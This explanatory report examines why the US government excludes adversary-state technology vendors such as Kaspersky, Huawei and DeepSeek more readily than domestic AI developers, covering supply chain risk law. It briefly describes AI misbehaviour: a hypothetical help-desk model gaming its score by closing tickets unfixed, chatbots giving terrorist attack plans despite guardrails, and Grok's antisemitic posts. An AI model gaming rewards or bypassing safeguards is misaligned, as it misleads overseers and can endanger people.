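# Why governments exclude foreign technology vendors readily but rarely exclude domestic ones

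## What it means to exclude a vendor, and the pattern to be explained

A vendor exclusion is a government order that bars a named supplier or product from the government's own computer systems or contracts. The best-known American exclusions concern companies from countries that Washington treats as hostile. On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) directed most federal agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a company based in Moscow. Under the DHS order, *BOD 17-01*, agencies had 30 days to find the software on their systems and 60 days to draw up a removal plan, and they had to start carrying out the plan at 90 days. DHS acted as a precaution, because officials feared what the Russian state might do with Kaspersky's access to federal computers.

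The US government has been more patient with American AI models. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted racist and antisemitic comments. A lawsuit filed in January 2026 on behalf of more than a hundred people alleged that poor safeguards had let users turn photographs of them into sexual images. Federal use of Grok still spread, according to FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI’s Grok*. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was testing the chatbot for general questions and summaries, the health department listed xAI among the vendors behind its drafting and social media tools, and any agency could get Grok for 42 cents.

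Other American models besides Grok also have a public record of failure. In November, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the safety guardrails on all four. The finding shows how widespread the weakness is, but it does not yet show how agencies respond.

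The comparison with Kaspersky is imperfect because antivirus software needs broad access to the machine it protects, and a chatbot that drafts letters does not. That may explain some of the difference in treatment.

### The responses open to a government

An agency that has lost confidence in a product has milder options than excluding its maker, the mildest being to ask for a fix. In 2025, Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) because the agency had the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

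A government can also restrict where staff may use a product. The General Services Administration (GSA) kept Grok-4 off its experimental platform for federal employees. Its assessment concluded that the model fell short of the "safety and alignment expectations" for ordinary government work, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic standoff*, which relays *Wall Street Journal* reporting. The Pentagon meanwhile went ahead with bringing Grok into classified work, so a restriction by one part of the government did not bind another.

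Officials have to explain even less when they let a contract lapse, though the vendor loses more. GSA's 42-cent agreement for Grok runs until March 2027, and if officials do nothing, it will end without anyone having to find fault with xAI or hear its side.

Suspension and debarment are harsher. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchasing, lets an agency bar a company from new contracts across the executive branch, either temporarily during an investigation (suspension) or for a fixed term, usually no more than three years (debarment). Typical grounds are fraud, other crimes and a bad record on earlier contracts. The procedure protects the government from dishonest or unreliable contractors but does little about copies of a product already running on government machines.

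Exclusion by name on security grounds is at the top of the scale. Officials or legislators identify a company or product as a danger, ban it, and order installed copies removed. The Kaspersky order covered both agencies' own systems and those that contractors ran for them.

Suspension, debarment and exclusion by name all count as exclusion because each bars a vendor by order. Repairs, restrictions and lapsed contracts do not count. The cases of Kaspersky, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and Anthropic concern exclusion by name.

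Some measures are borderline. On 11 July 2017, two months before the DHS order, GSA removed Kaspersky from its list of approved vendors (Center for Internet Security, *Cyber Alert*, 2017). This was a restriction rather than an exclusion, because it closed a convenient way of buying the software but left every installed copy in place. In 2024, by contrast, the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from selling antivirus software or cybersecurity services to anyone in the United States. That is a market ban, which goes well beyond a government's decisions about what to buy for itself.

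Weak sales are different from exclusion, though the two are easy to confuse. An agency that has declined to buy a product can change its mind at any time, but if an order bars the purchase, someone with the authority to lift it has to do so first. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* counted more than 400 AI uses in the 2025 federal inventories that name a vendor. Three involved xAI or Grok, compared with 234 for technology based on OpenAI's models and 26 for Claude. The inventories usually leave out national security uses, so the Pentagon's share is hard to see. Agencies could have bought Grok at any point in the preceding eight months, but they mostly didn't.

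### The bodies that act

Several bodies share these powers. DHS issues binding directives to civilian agencies about the security of their systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS since 2018, now administers them. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) decides for its own national security systems, which DHS directives do not cover. GSA negotiates purchasing agreements that agencies across the government can use. Congress can ban a named company by law, as it did with Kaspersky in December 2017. *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Tatel, 2018), the appeals court opinion that rejected the company's challenge, describes how the statute extended the prohibition to the whole federal government from October 2018.

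### Threat, vulnerability and risk

The law DHS used against Kaspersky allows directives against a known or reasonably suspected "information security threat, vulnerability, or risk". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, distinguishes these three terms, though in everyday speech people use them to mean nearly the same thing.

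NIST's glossary defines a threat as "any circumstance or event with the potential to adversely impact" an organisation through an information system, for instance by destroying or disclosing data. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, or in the procedures and controls around it, that a threat source could exploit or trigger. Risk, in the same glossary, combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. An unlocked door is a vulnerability, a burglary is a threat, and the risk depends on what is in the house and how often burglars come by.

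None of these definitions requires an enemy. NIST's *threat source* entry covers both deliberate exploitation of a vulnerability and situations that may trigger one accidentally. Its *vulnerability* entry also covers both cases, and one version of that entry comes from the glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets policy for the government's most sensitive networks. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* lists hostile attack as one type of threat source, alongside human error, failures of an organisation's own hardware or software, and disasters or accidents beyond its control. The guide gives the example of a server going offline, which could result from an outside attack, a malicious or careless administrator, a hardware fault or a power cut.

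The guide does distinguish attackers from accidents in how assessors estimate likelihood. They typically consider an adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets, and use historical evidence and other data for everything else. An official can therefore judge a product dangerous from what is known about a hostile state, before anything has gone wrong. When no attacker is suspected, the official needs a record of failures, or at least an estimate of how often they will happen, to reach the same judgement. For a new AI model, there may be little of either.

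The laws that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier also have their own definitions of supply chain risk, which differ from each other, so NIST's vocabulary does not determine what a given statute means.

### Misalignment, and why nobody can look it up in the code

Misalignment is an AI model's pursuit of aims or behaviour that its developer and user did not intend. Suppose a developer trains a model to handle help-desk requests and scores it on the number of tickets it closes. The model learns to mark tickets as resolved without fixing anything. This can happen without an attack or an ordinary component failure, because training rewarded the model for closing tickets whether or not it fixed the problems.

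Many publicised failures are of a different kind. When the government's auditors got attack plans from four chatbots, the models were helping the user, and the safeguards failed to stop them. When Claude refused the CDC's prompts, it was applying limits that came with the commercial version. Grok's antisemitic posts are closer to misalignment, assuming xAI did not want them.

Misalignment is harder to inspect for than an ordinary software defect. Programmers write a conventional program instruction by instruction, and a reviewer who suspects a hidden purpose can in principle find the lines that serve it. A large language model, the type of system behind Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, also has code, but the code is fairly short and mostly describes how to multiply and add very large tables of numbers. The model's behaviour depends on those numbers, so the same code with different numbers is a different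 model. There are billions of them, and no single number stands for an aim. A training procedure, not a person, set them by repeatedly scoring the model's outputs and nudging each number slightly in whichever direction would have improved the score.

Watching the model at work is of limited help. During training, a model that fixes the problems in tickets may score the same as one that merely closes the tickets, and nobody will find the difference unless they check the right ticket. Tests cover only the situations that testers thought of. Researchers can trace parts of what happens inside a model, but they have no reliable way to determine its goals.

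In the Anthropic litigation, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that language models can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the danger grows when a model acts with little human supervision. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. An argument for excluding one vendor because its model is opaque would therefore apply to every other supplier of such models.

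### The pattern, stated carefully

"Governments exclude foreign vendors readily but rarely exclude domestic ones" is a fair first approximation, but each of its main words needs trimming.

"Foreign" mostly means "from an adversary state". Kaspersky is Russian, and Huawei and DeepSeek are Chinese. Where a vendor is incorporated matters much less than who could put pressure on its headquarters. Tatel records that the two companies that sued over the Kaspersky ban were a Massachusetts corporation and its British parent, but being based in those places did not help them. A domestic vendor has its headquarters in the country whose government is buying and answers to that country's courts.

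"Readily" here refers to the decision to exclude a vendor; removing its products can take much longer. DHS ordered agencies to remove Kaspersky software based on an assessment of risk, and did not have to prove that the company had done anything wrong. But agencies did not have to begin removing the software until 90 days after the order, and then had to report their progress every 30 days until they finished. The order did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. Congress's wider ban took effect more than a year after the DHS order.

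Governments do sometimes exclude domestic vendors. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The government says it could no longer trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models, while Anthropic says the government was punishing it for its public views. A California court set aside a designation under one statute in August, but a federal appeals court upheld another under a different statute in September (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported on 18 November in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposes this.

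So the pattern is narrower than a general rule that governments exclude foreign vendors and keep domestic ones. US officials have excluded vendors from adversary states largely because of what those states could make the vendors do. American AI suppliers whose models failed publicly have mostly kept their government customers, though sometimes the models were repaired or restricted. The main exclusion of an American AI developer followed a dispute over how the government could use a model whose capabilities the Secretary of War had called "exquisite".

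The evidence is uneven because formal exclusions produce orders, statutes and lawsuits, while an agency that quietly stops using a model may leave no public record. The New Republic's *Trump Team Finally Realizes Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Is a Disaster*, an opinionated piece that also draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, describes agencies moving away from Grok over security worries. If agencies often drop domestic products without announcing it, governments are less tolerant of domestic suppliers than a count of formal exclusions would suggest.

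## How Kaspersky, Huawei and DeepSeek were removed

US officials used much the same argument against all three companies. Spelled out, it has four premises:

- The product has deep access, either to the systems it runs on or to what people type into it.
- A hostile state can compel or pressure the vendor into sharing that access, or can exploit it without the vendor's knowledge.
- That state has a motive for doing so and a record of similar operations.
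- Another product can do the same job.

Officials conclude that the product should be removed, whether or not anyone has misused it. A vendor has few ways to rebut this argument. A clean record does not contradict any of its premises, and a company cannot change the laws of the country where it is headquartered. Kaspersky and Huawei both offered to let outsiders inspect their products, but inspectors can learn little about what a government might demand in the future.

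### Kaspersky: what the government knew in 2017

Congress publicly discussed Kaspersky before DHS acted. At a Senate hearing in March 2017, Senator Marco Rubio asked a panel of experts whether they would be comfortable with Kaspersky products on their own devices. One said that Kaspersky was not an arm of the Russian government, while another would not use or recommend the software, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2018). In May, the heads of six intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), told senators that they would not use Kaspersky software either.

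The company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky, wrote to the Secretary of Homeland Security in July and offered any information that might help. DHS thanked him in August and promised to contact him again shortly. He heard nothing more until the removal order of 13 September.

There was good evidence that Kaspersky's software had extensive access to the computers it ran on. Antivirus software has to open files to scan them, and it needs high-level privileges to deal with any threats it finds. The Department of Homeland Security's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Application for a Preliminary Injunction* (2018) describes how a hostile operator could use those powers to install malicious code disguised as a security update, withhold an update that a machine needed, or copy almost any file on the pretext of inspecting it. Kaspersky's software also sent some customer data to servers in Russia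 or accessible from there. But the memorandum acknowledges that most of these features are common to commercial antivirus products. Competitors' software would therefore also be dangerous in the wrong hands.

The Russian state's hold over Kaspersky set it apart. DHS argued that Russian law obliges companies to assist the Federal Security Service (FSB), the country's domestic intelligence agency, and lets the FSB intercept traffic crossing Russian networks. Kaspersky also needed FSB licences to do business. Sean Kanuck, an expert witness, told a House subcommittee in October that these surveillance laws could give the Russian government access to federal computers through Kaspersky even if the company did nothing to help.

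After issuing the order, DHS strengthened this part of its case with an opinion on Russian law by Peter Maggs, a law professor at the University of Illinois. The opinion supported the department's reading, and DHS relied on it in its final decision of 6 December. Kaspersky Lab's *Complaint* (2017) objected that the final decision contained new facts and arguments that the company had never had a chance to answer. The government replied that the Constitution did not entitle Kaspersky to respond to Maggs.

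The evidence of personal ties was more mixed. Government lawyers said that Kaspersky technicians worked alongside the FSB on investigations, that the chief operating officer was a former lieutenant-colonel in the Russian military, and that the company's top lawyer had served in the KGB. Kaspersky complained that DHS had built its case largely on uncorroborated news stories, some with anonymous sources, from outlets including *The Rachel Maddow Show* and Fox News. It also quoted Jeanette Manfra, the DHS official who wrote the supporting memoranda, telling Congress that she could not "make a judgement based off of press reporting". DHS also had classified material, and outsiders cannot tell how much it would add, but the department maintained that the public evidence was enough by itself.

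Russia's motive and record were hardly in dispute. The Director of National Intelligence had told senators that Russia had an advanced offensive cyber programme, and had pointed to its interference in the 2016 election. That evidence concerned Russian operations in general, and DHS did not need to show that Kaspersky had taken part in any of them. Elaine Duke, the acting secretary, wrote that the risks existed whether or not anyone had already used the products maliciously. One section of the memorandum behind her final decision was titled "No Need for Evidence of Wrongdoing". Manfra testified that the government had no conclusive evidence that Kaspersky had facilitated a breach of government systems.

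News outlets reported in 2017 that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky software to steal classified material from an NSA contractor's computer, according to Better Regulation's *BIS issues first ICTS ban prohibiting sales and updates to Kaspersky products*. If true, the theft would be strong evidence that Russia could exploit the software, with or without the company's help, but DHS's reasoning did not depend on it.

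Officials mostly took the availability of a substitute for granted. Fourteen agencies found Kaspersky products on their systems, and all active federal licences were worth less than $54,000 in total, about 0.03% of the company's annual American sales. But Grant Schneider, the federal government's chief information security officer, said in a court declaration that switching antivirus software normally takes considerable money and resources, because an agency has to test the new product, install it and get permission to run it. DHS required agencies to list these costs in their removal plans, along with any security functions they would lose and the replacements they had chosen, but it did not make removal conditional on what they reported.

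### The 90-day clock

The 90-day interval gave agencies time to prepare and Kaspersky time to object. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notification of Issuance of Binding Operational Directive 17-01* (2017) invited the company, and anyone else whose business the order affected, to submit evidence within 45 days. DHS could then change its decision before agencies had to start removing anything on day 90. Kaspersky got an extra week, filed a long response on 10 November and met officials on 29 November. Nobody else responded. Duke upheld the order without changes a week after the meeting.

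By then some agencies had already removed the software, as Manfra told Congress on 14 November, before she had read Kaspersky's submission. On 13 December, a day after the 90-day mark, another DHS official, Christopher Krebs, said the government was "for the most part" done removing Kaspersky-branded antivirus products. The company argued that the early removals made its right of reply illusory. DHS answered that it had not told anyone to move early and that agencies had acted under their own duty to manage security risks. Both accounts can be true. The review could still have reversed the order, but a reversal in December would have come too late for much of the installed software.

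Congress passed its own ban while the review was still under way. A Senate committee had proposed in July to keep Kaspersky software out of the Pentagon, and Senator Jeanne Shaheen then sought to extend the ban to every federal agency. The wider ban became Section 1634 of the defence act for fiscal 2018, which the president signed on 12 December 2017. It bars agencies from using any hardware, software or services that Kaspersky developed "in whole or in part". This includes Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, which the DHS order did not cover. The statute also applies to national security systems, which are outside DHS's authority.

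Finding embedded Kaspersky code took more work than uninstalling an antivirus program. Government lawyers called it "arduous" because agencies had to search hardware and software that did not have Kaspersky's name on it. Congress gave them until 1 October 2018.

### Why the courts called the ban preventive

Kaspersky sued twice. In its suit against DHS, the company claimed that the department had denied it due process and had too little evidence. The trial court dismissed that suit in May 2018 without deciding either point, because the statute banned everything that the DHS order banned and more, so a victory over DHS would have gained the company nothing. No court ruled on whether DHS had enough evidence.

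The other suit argued that the statute was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The government conceded that Section 1634 singled out Kaspersky, and the judges assumed that the constitutional ban protects companies as well as people. The remaining dispute was whether losing federal business counted as punishment.

In November 2018 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Congress had not punished Kaspersky by banning its software from federal networks. Judge Tatel's opinion gave most weight to the functional test, in which a judge identifies the law's purpose and the burden it imposes, then asks whether the burden is so excessive that the stated purpose looks like a cover for punishment. The court found that protecting federal networks was plainly a legitimate purpose. Congress had heard that Russia was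 able and willing to attack them and that Kaspersky gave it a way in. The court considered the burden modest because the government had stopped only its own use of the software, and everyone else could still buy it. It also said Congress did not have to wait for provable harm before acting.

Kaspersky proposed gentler measures, including giving the ban an expiry date, letting agencies keep the software if the company left Russia, and exempting its services. Tatel replied that an expiry date would protect federal systems less well, and that closing the Russian business would only replace one burden with another. Kaspersky also said it would have preferred debarment, which comes with procedural protections. But debarment would have left installed copies in place, and the company would still have lost its federal customers, an outcome Tatel called "the worst of all worlds".

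Kaspersky's stronger argument was that Congress had singled it out. Other technology firms also had servers or customers in Russia, and Congress could have written a general rule for all of them. The court accepted that Kaspersky was not the only gap in the government's defences, but held that lawmakers could deal first with the company that the experts had warned them about. It also noted that the same section of the act ordered a wider review of how agencies remove suspect products. In December 2018, a few weeks after the ruling, Congress passed a general exclusion statute.

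The court found the other two tests, history and motive, easier to decide. Past bills of attainder had barred individuals from professions or branded them disloyal, including former Confederates and communists. Tatel doubted that a corporation feels disgrace as a person does, and Kaspersky remained free to sell cybersecurity products elsewhere. The company's only evidence of intent to punish was a set of remarks by Shaheen, which the court read as concern about security.

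Tatel treated the congressional hearings as evidence of what lawmakers had been told, and expressly did not rely on the testimony being true. The ruling therefore supports Congress's right to act on a reasonable suspicion, but does not decide whether the suspicion was correct.

### From a government ban to a market ban

For more than five years after the ruling, private customers in the United States could still buy the software. The Commerce Department ended that in June 2024 under rules that let it block foreign technology transactions posing an "undue or unacceptable" security risk, the standard given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination*. Kaspersky had to stop making new sales agreements from 20 July and stop supplying updates on 29 September. The bureau said people who kept using the software would face no penalty but would do so at their own risk. An antivirus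 program soon loses much of its usefulness without updates, so the measure was likely to make most customers stop using the software even though it remained legal to use.

The department relied on the same premises as DHS. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said Russia had repeatedly shown the "capability and intent" to exploit Russian companies (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Officials also worried about other firms selling Kaspersky code under their own names, because a buyer who did not know the code's source might install it on a network holding sensitive data (Covington, *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule*, 2024).

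Kaspersky (2024) objected that the decision rested on geopolitics and "theoretical concerns", and said it had offered to let a trusted third party verify its products. Verification might well have found hidden code in a given version of the software. It would be less useful against a later malicious update, unless the verifier also controlled updates, and it would not change Kaspersky's obligations under Russian law.

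### Huawei: a weaker public record and a much larger bill

Huawei makes base stations, routers and switches that carry phone and internet traffic. American officials had objected to some of its business deals before October 2012. That month, the House Intelligence Committee published a report on Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker. The committee concluded that it could not trust either company to be free of foreign state influence. It recommended that agencies and their contractors keep both companies' equipment out of government systems, and urged private network operators to look for other suppliers.

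The committee worried about access because whoever controls a network's switches may be able to copy or interrupt the traffic passing through them. It said it had not tried to review the technical weaknesses of particular products. In 2019 the board overseeing a British centre that examined Huawei products reported serious engineering defects, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. A hostile state can exploit defects that it did not plant, so the British findings supported the worry about access without showing that anyone had used such access.

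The committee cited Chinese state-security law and the Communist Party committee inside Huawei as evidence that Beijing could compel the company to cooperate. It complained that Huawei would not explain its relationship with the Party and the government, and it counted the evasive answers against the company. Later critics could cite a clearer text, China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Huawei has said that the law does not oblige it to give Beijing secret access to customers' networks and that it would refuse such a request. Outsiders have little reason to rely on that promise, since no independent court would protect a Chinese company that defied the security services.

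China's extensive cyber-espionage against the United States motivated Huawei's removal. As with Kaspersky, though, there was much more public evidence about the state than about the vendor. The committee kept part of its evidence in a classified annex, and Huawei denied spying for China.

Congress at first imposed a limited ban. The defence act for fiscal 2018, the same act that excluded Kaspersky, barred Huawei and ZTE equipment from the Pentagon's nuclear deterrence and homeland defence missions. The broad exclusion came a year later in Section 889 of the defence act for fiscal 2019, which became law in August 2018. It has two main parts:

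- Since August 2019, agencies may not buy equipment or services that use covered Huawei or ZTE equipment as a substantial or essential component, or as critical technology.
- Since August 2020, agencies may not sign or renew contracts with companies that themselves use such equipment in that way, even when the equipment has nothing to do with the federal work.

Section 889 also covers video surveillance and radio equipment from three other Chinese companies. Section 1634, the Kaspersky statute, bans *use*, so agencies had to remove what they already owned, whereas Section 889 bans purchases and contracts and does not expressly order agencies to remove equipment they have already bought. Its rule on contractors reaches further than anything in the Kaspersky ban because private companies must choose between their Huawei equipment and their federal customers. The statute allows waivers, and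 the Pentagon needed a temporary one when the contractor rule took effect. It also has exceptions for some connections to other carriers' networks and for equipment that cannot read or redirect users' traffic.

Huawei sued in Texas in March 2019. Like Kaspersky, it argued that the law was a bill of attainder, and it also argued that the law violated due process and the separation of powers. A federal judge ruled against Huawei in February 2020, drawing on the Kaspersky decision. He reasoned that Congress had restricted how the government spends its own money and that Huawei could still do business with others.

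In Huawei's case, the weakest premise was that a substitute was available. Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung made comparable equipment, but small rural carriers had bought from Huawei because it was cheap, and replacing its equipment meant sending crews to towers across large, thinly populated areas. In March 2020 Congress created a programme to reimburse these carriers for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment, and later that year it provided $1.9 billion. The Federal Communications Commission accepted costs of about $4.98 billion, so at first it could cover only around 40% of each carrier's approved costs. Congress authorised the remaining $3.08 billion in December 2024, more than twelve years after the House committee's report.

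Those figures cover private networks, not what agencies spent to comply with Section 889. The government excluded the equipment even though it was already in wide use, and as a result removal took years and the government had to pay for much of the work.

### DeepSeek: two products under one name

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer owned by the investment firm High-Flyer, released its R1 model in January 2025. People can use R1 through DeepSeek's app or website, which send their questions to the company's servers. DeepSeek stores this data in China, according to its privacy policy. People can also download the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it on their own computers, or they can rent it from an American cloud company. Neither option requires sending questions to DeepSeek.

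The foreign-control argument fits DeepSeek's hosted app well. The company stated where the data went, so officials didn't have to infer it from technical features, as DHS had done with Kaspersky. Like Huawei, DeepSeek was subject to Chinese law. The app had narrower access than an antivirus program because it received mainly what users typed and some information about their devices, but a careless official could still type in a great deal. There were many substitutes. The main assumption was that the Chinese state would ask for the data.

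Much less of the argument applies to weights running on an American server, because the developer cannot read the conversations or update a copy that somebody else controls. Beijing could still have pressed the developer to train hidden behaviour or political bias into the model before release, and US government testers later reported security weaknesses in the models. Excluding the weights therefore requires evidence, or an assumption, about what is inside the model, whereas a government can exclude the app knowing only where its server is.

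The first bans on DeepSeek came within days and mostly covered the app. In late January 2025, the US Navy warned its personnel not to use DeepSeek for work or personal use. At the end of the month, NASA blocked it on agency devices and networks, and Texas became the first state to ban it on government devices. New York and Virginia followed in February. The Commerce Department later told staff not to open DeepSeek apps or websites on government equipment. These orders generally protected official devices and data. The Navy's warning was broad enough to also cover a downloaded model, but an order that blocks a website or phone app does not clearly stop an agency from running the model's weights on its own server.

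Governments friendly to the United States acted at about the same time. In early February, Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek products, applications and web services from government systems and devices. The order covers more than the app and could include downloaded models. Taiwan barred government bodies from using DeepSeek, and several South Korean ministries blocked access to it. Privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea also restricted the app for the general public, but they were enforcing data-protection law, not deciding what governments could use.

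In February 2025 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, modelled on an earlier law against TikTok. It would require agencies to remove the DeepSeek application, and any successor application or service from High-Flyer, with exceptions for national security and research. The bill focuses on applications and services, so it is uncertain how it would affect model weights that an agency hosts itself.

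The provisions that Congress did enact were in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. It contains two DeepSeek bans with different wording. According to Lawfare, most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has been part of the annual defence bill.

Section 1532 applies to the Pentagon and covers AI that DeepSeek or High-Flyer developed, according to the summary in AGORA, a public database of AI laws (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). Because the definition depends on who developed the AI, it covers the model's weights as well as the app, wherever the model runs. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* also lists systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among those the Pentagon may not use or acquire. The Pentagon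 had 30 days from enactment to exclude and remove covered AI, and contractors may not use it in their Pentagon work, according to ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) adds that the Secretary of Defense can grant waivers case by case, for instance for scientific research.

Section 6604 bars DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems. It uses the term "covered application", according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, and gives the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write initial standards and guidelines. Like the Gottheimer and LaHood bill, it most clearly covers the app. Neither section covers ordinary civilian agencies, so a health or farm agency has to rely on its own orders.

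The law firm Freshfields compares these provisions with Section 889 and warns that contractors will have to investigate the origins and ownership of the AI they use. That may be harder than finding a Huawei router, because developers have used DeepSeek's weights and outputs to build their own models, and a company that buys one may not know it was built that way. The short definition does not clearly settle whether DeepSeek still counts as the developer after somebody else has retrained the model.

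The table below gives the main dates. "Completed removal" means something different for each vendor because Section 889 restricts purchases and contracts, while the other statutes also cover products already in use.

| Vendor | First public warning | First order | Statutory ban | Completed removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | March 2017, Senate hearing | 13 September 2017, DHS order to civilian agencies | Signed 12 December 2017; in force 1 October 2018 | Branded products mostly gone by 13 December 2017; legal deadline for all Kaspersky code 1 October 2018 |
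| Huawei | October 2012, House committee report (objections to individual deals came earlier) | Congress acted first, with a limited Pentagon ban in December 2017 | Section 889, signed August 2018; in force August 2019 for purchases and August 2020 for contractors' own use | No single deadline for government systems; rural carriers still needed replacement money in December 2024 |
| DeepSeek | January 2025, Navy warning | January 2025, bans by individual agencies and Texas | December 2025, for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Pentagon deadline January 2026; no common deadline for civilian agencies in the act |

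## What the law requires before a vendor can be excluded

Congress eventually banned Kaspersky, Huawei and DeepSeek by name. To exclude another company without waiting for Congress, an agency needs a general power, and the Pentagon has two. Section 3252, in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, grew out of the defence act for fiscal 2011 and protects the Pentagon's national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) followed in December 2018. Agency heads across the executive branch can use its exclusion power, in Section 4713 of Title 41. Both statutes let officials exclude a source to reduce "supply chain risk", but they define the term differently.

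### Two definitions of supply chain risk

The older definition is in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* and the newer one in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*. They compare as follows:

| Element | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
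| At what stage | Anywhere from design to operation and maintenance | The same, plus disposal and retirement |
| To what | A national security system | Almost any information technology, including cloud services, telecoms and devices with computing built in |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it |

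Section 3252 does not define "adversary". The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying the law described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The senators who drafted the law worried that a globalised technology industry would let suppliers slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military networks. These concerns were mostly about foreign threats. But Congress did not write "foreign adversary", so an American who set out to sabotage a weapons system could plausibly count as an adversary. It is much harder to apply the word to an American company that argues openly with its customer, and the California court held that Anthropic did not qualify.

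Under FASCSA, officials do not have to show that anyone is an adversary. The statute refers to "any person," a broad term that in federal law ordinarily includes companies. But FASCSA also bars an agency from excluding an otherwise qualified source solely because it is foreign-owned. Officials would need further grounds, such as the evidence about Russian law that DHS assembled against Kaspersky.

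Under either definition, the person who might do the damage need not be the vendor. A loyal company with careless security can still give an intruder a way into its product. A government can therefore issue a designation (the formal finding that a vendor is a supply chain risk) without accusing the vendor of anything, although the vendor's customers may well see it as an accusation.

The verbs are harder to interpret. Sabotage is deliberate, and so is inserting something "maliciously", but the catch-all verb at the end of each list is less clear. Subverting a system means undermining it, whereas a person can manipulate a product simply by controlling how it works. Lawyers often read a catch-all in light of the words before it, which would mean that "otherwise manipulate" also requires some bad intent. Anthropic made this argument about FASCSA, and the D.C. Circuit rejected it.

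FASCSA also covers data extraction, which Section 3252 does not mention separately. That would matter for a product like DeepSeek's app, which sends users' questions to China openly and by design. An official could call this data extraction without having to argue that anyone had subverted the app.

Neither definition requires that harm has already happened or specifies how likely it must be, but both require somebody to act on the product. NIST counts faults and accidents as threat sources, but a failure that nobody caused deliberately does not fit easily under either statute.

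### The steps before an order

Section 3252 gives the vendor no right to advance notice of the decision. The Secretary of Defense, or the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force, must first consult procurement or other relevant officials. The secretary must then find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". A notice to the relevant congressional committees must summarise the risk assessment and explain which less intrusive measures the department considered and why it rejected them. The Pentagon's regulations also require a joint recommendation from specified officials, based on a risk assessment by the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence.

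The secretary may also keep the reasons secret after finding that disclosing them would put national security at greater risk than withholding them. The vendor then cannot contest the exclusion in a bid protest, the usual remedy for a company that has lost a federal contract, and the law's wording may bar other lawsuits too. Bidders do get a general warning in a standard contract clause, *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), in which the Pentagon reserves the right to consider non-public intelligence about them and their suppliers.

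FASCSA gives the vendor more of a hearing. In an ordinary case there are four steps:

1. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend action because they see a "significant" supply chain risk. They must review any risk assessment that the government's supply chain security body has made available.
2. The agency notifies the vendor and explains its reasons as far as national security and law enforcement allow. The vendor has 30 days to reply. The agency keeps this notice confidential until it decides.
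3. The agency head considers the reply, consults the chief information security officer and makes a written determination. It must include the same two findings that Section 3252 requires, on necessity and on milder measures, and state which purchases the exclusion covers.
4. The agency sends Congress the recommendation and a summary of its reasoning, including the milder measures it rejected.

The agency head must review each determination every year and can delegate the decision only to a very senior official. The power expires at the end of 2033.

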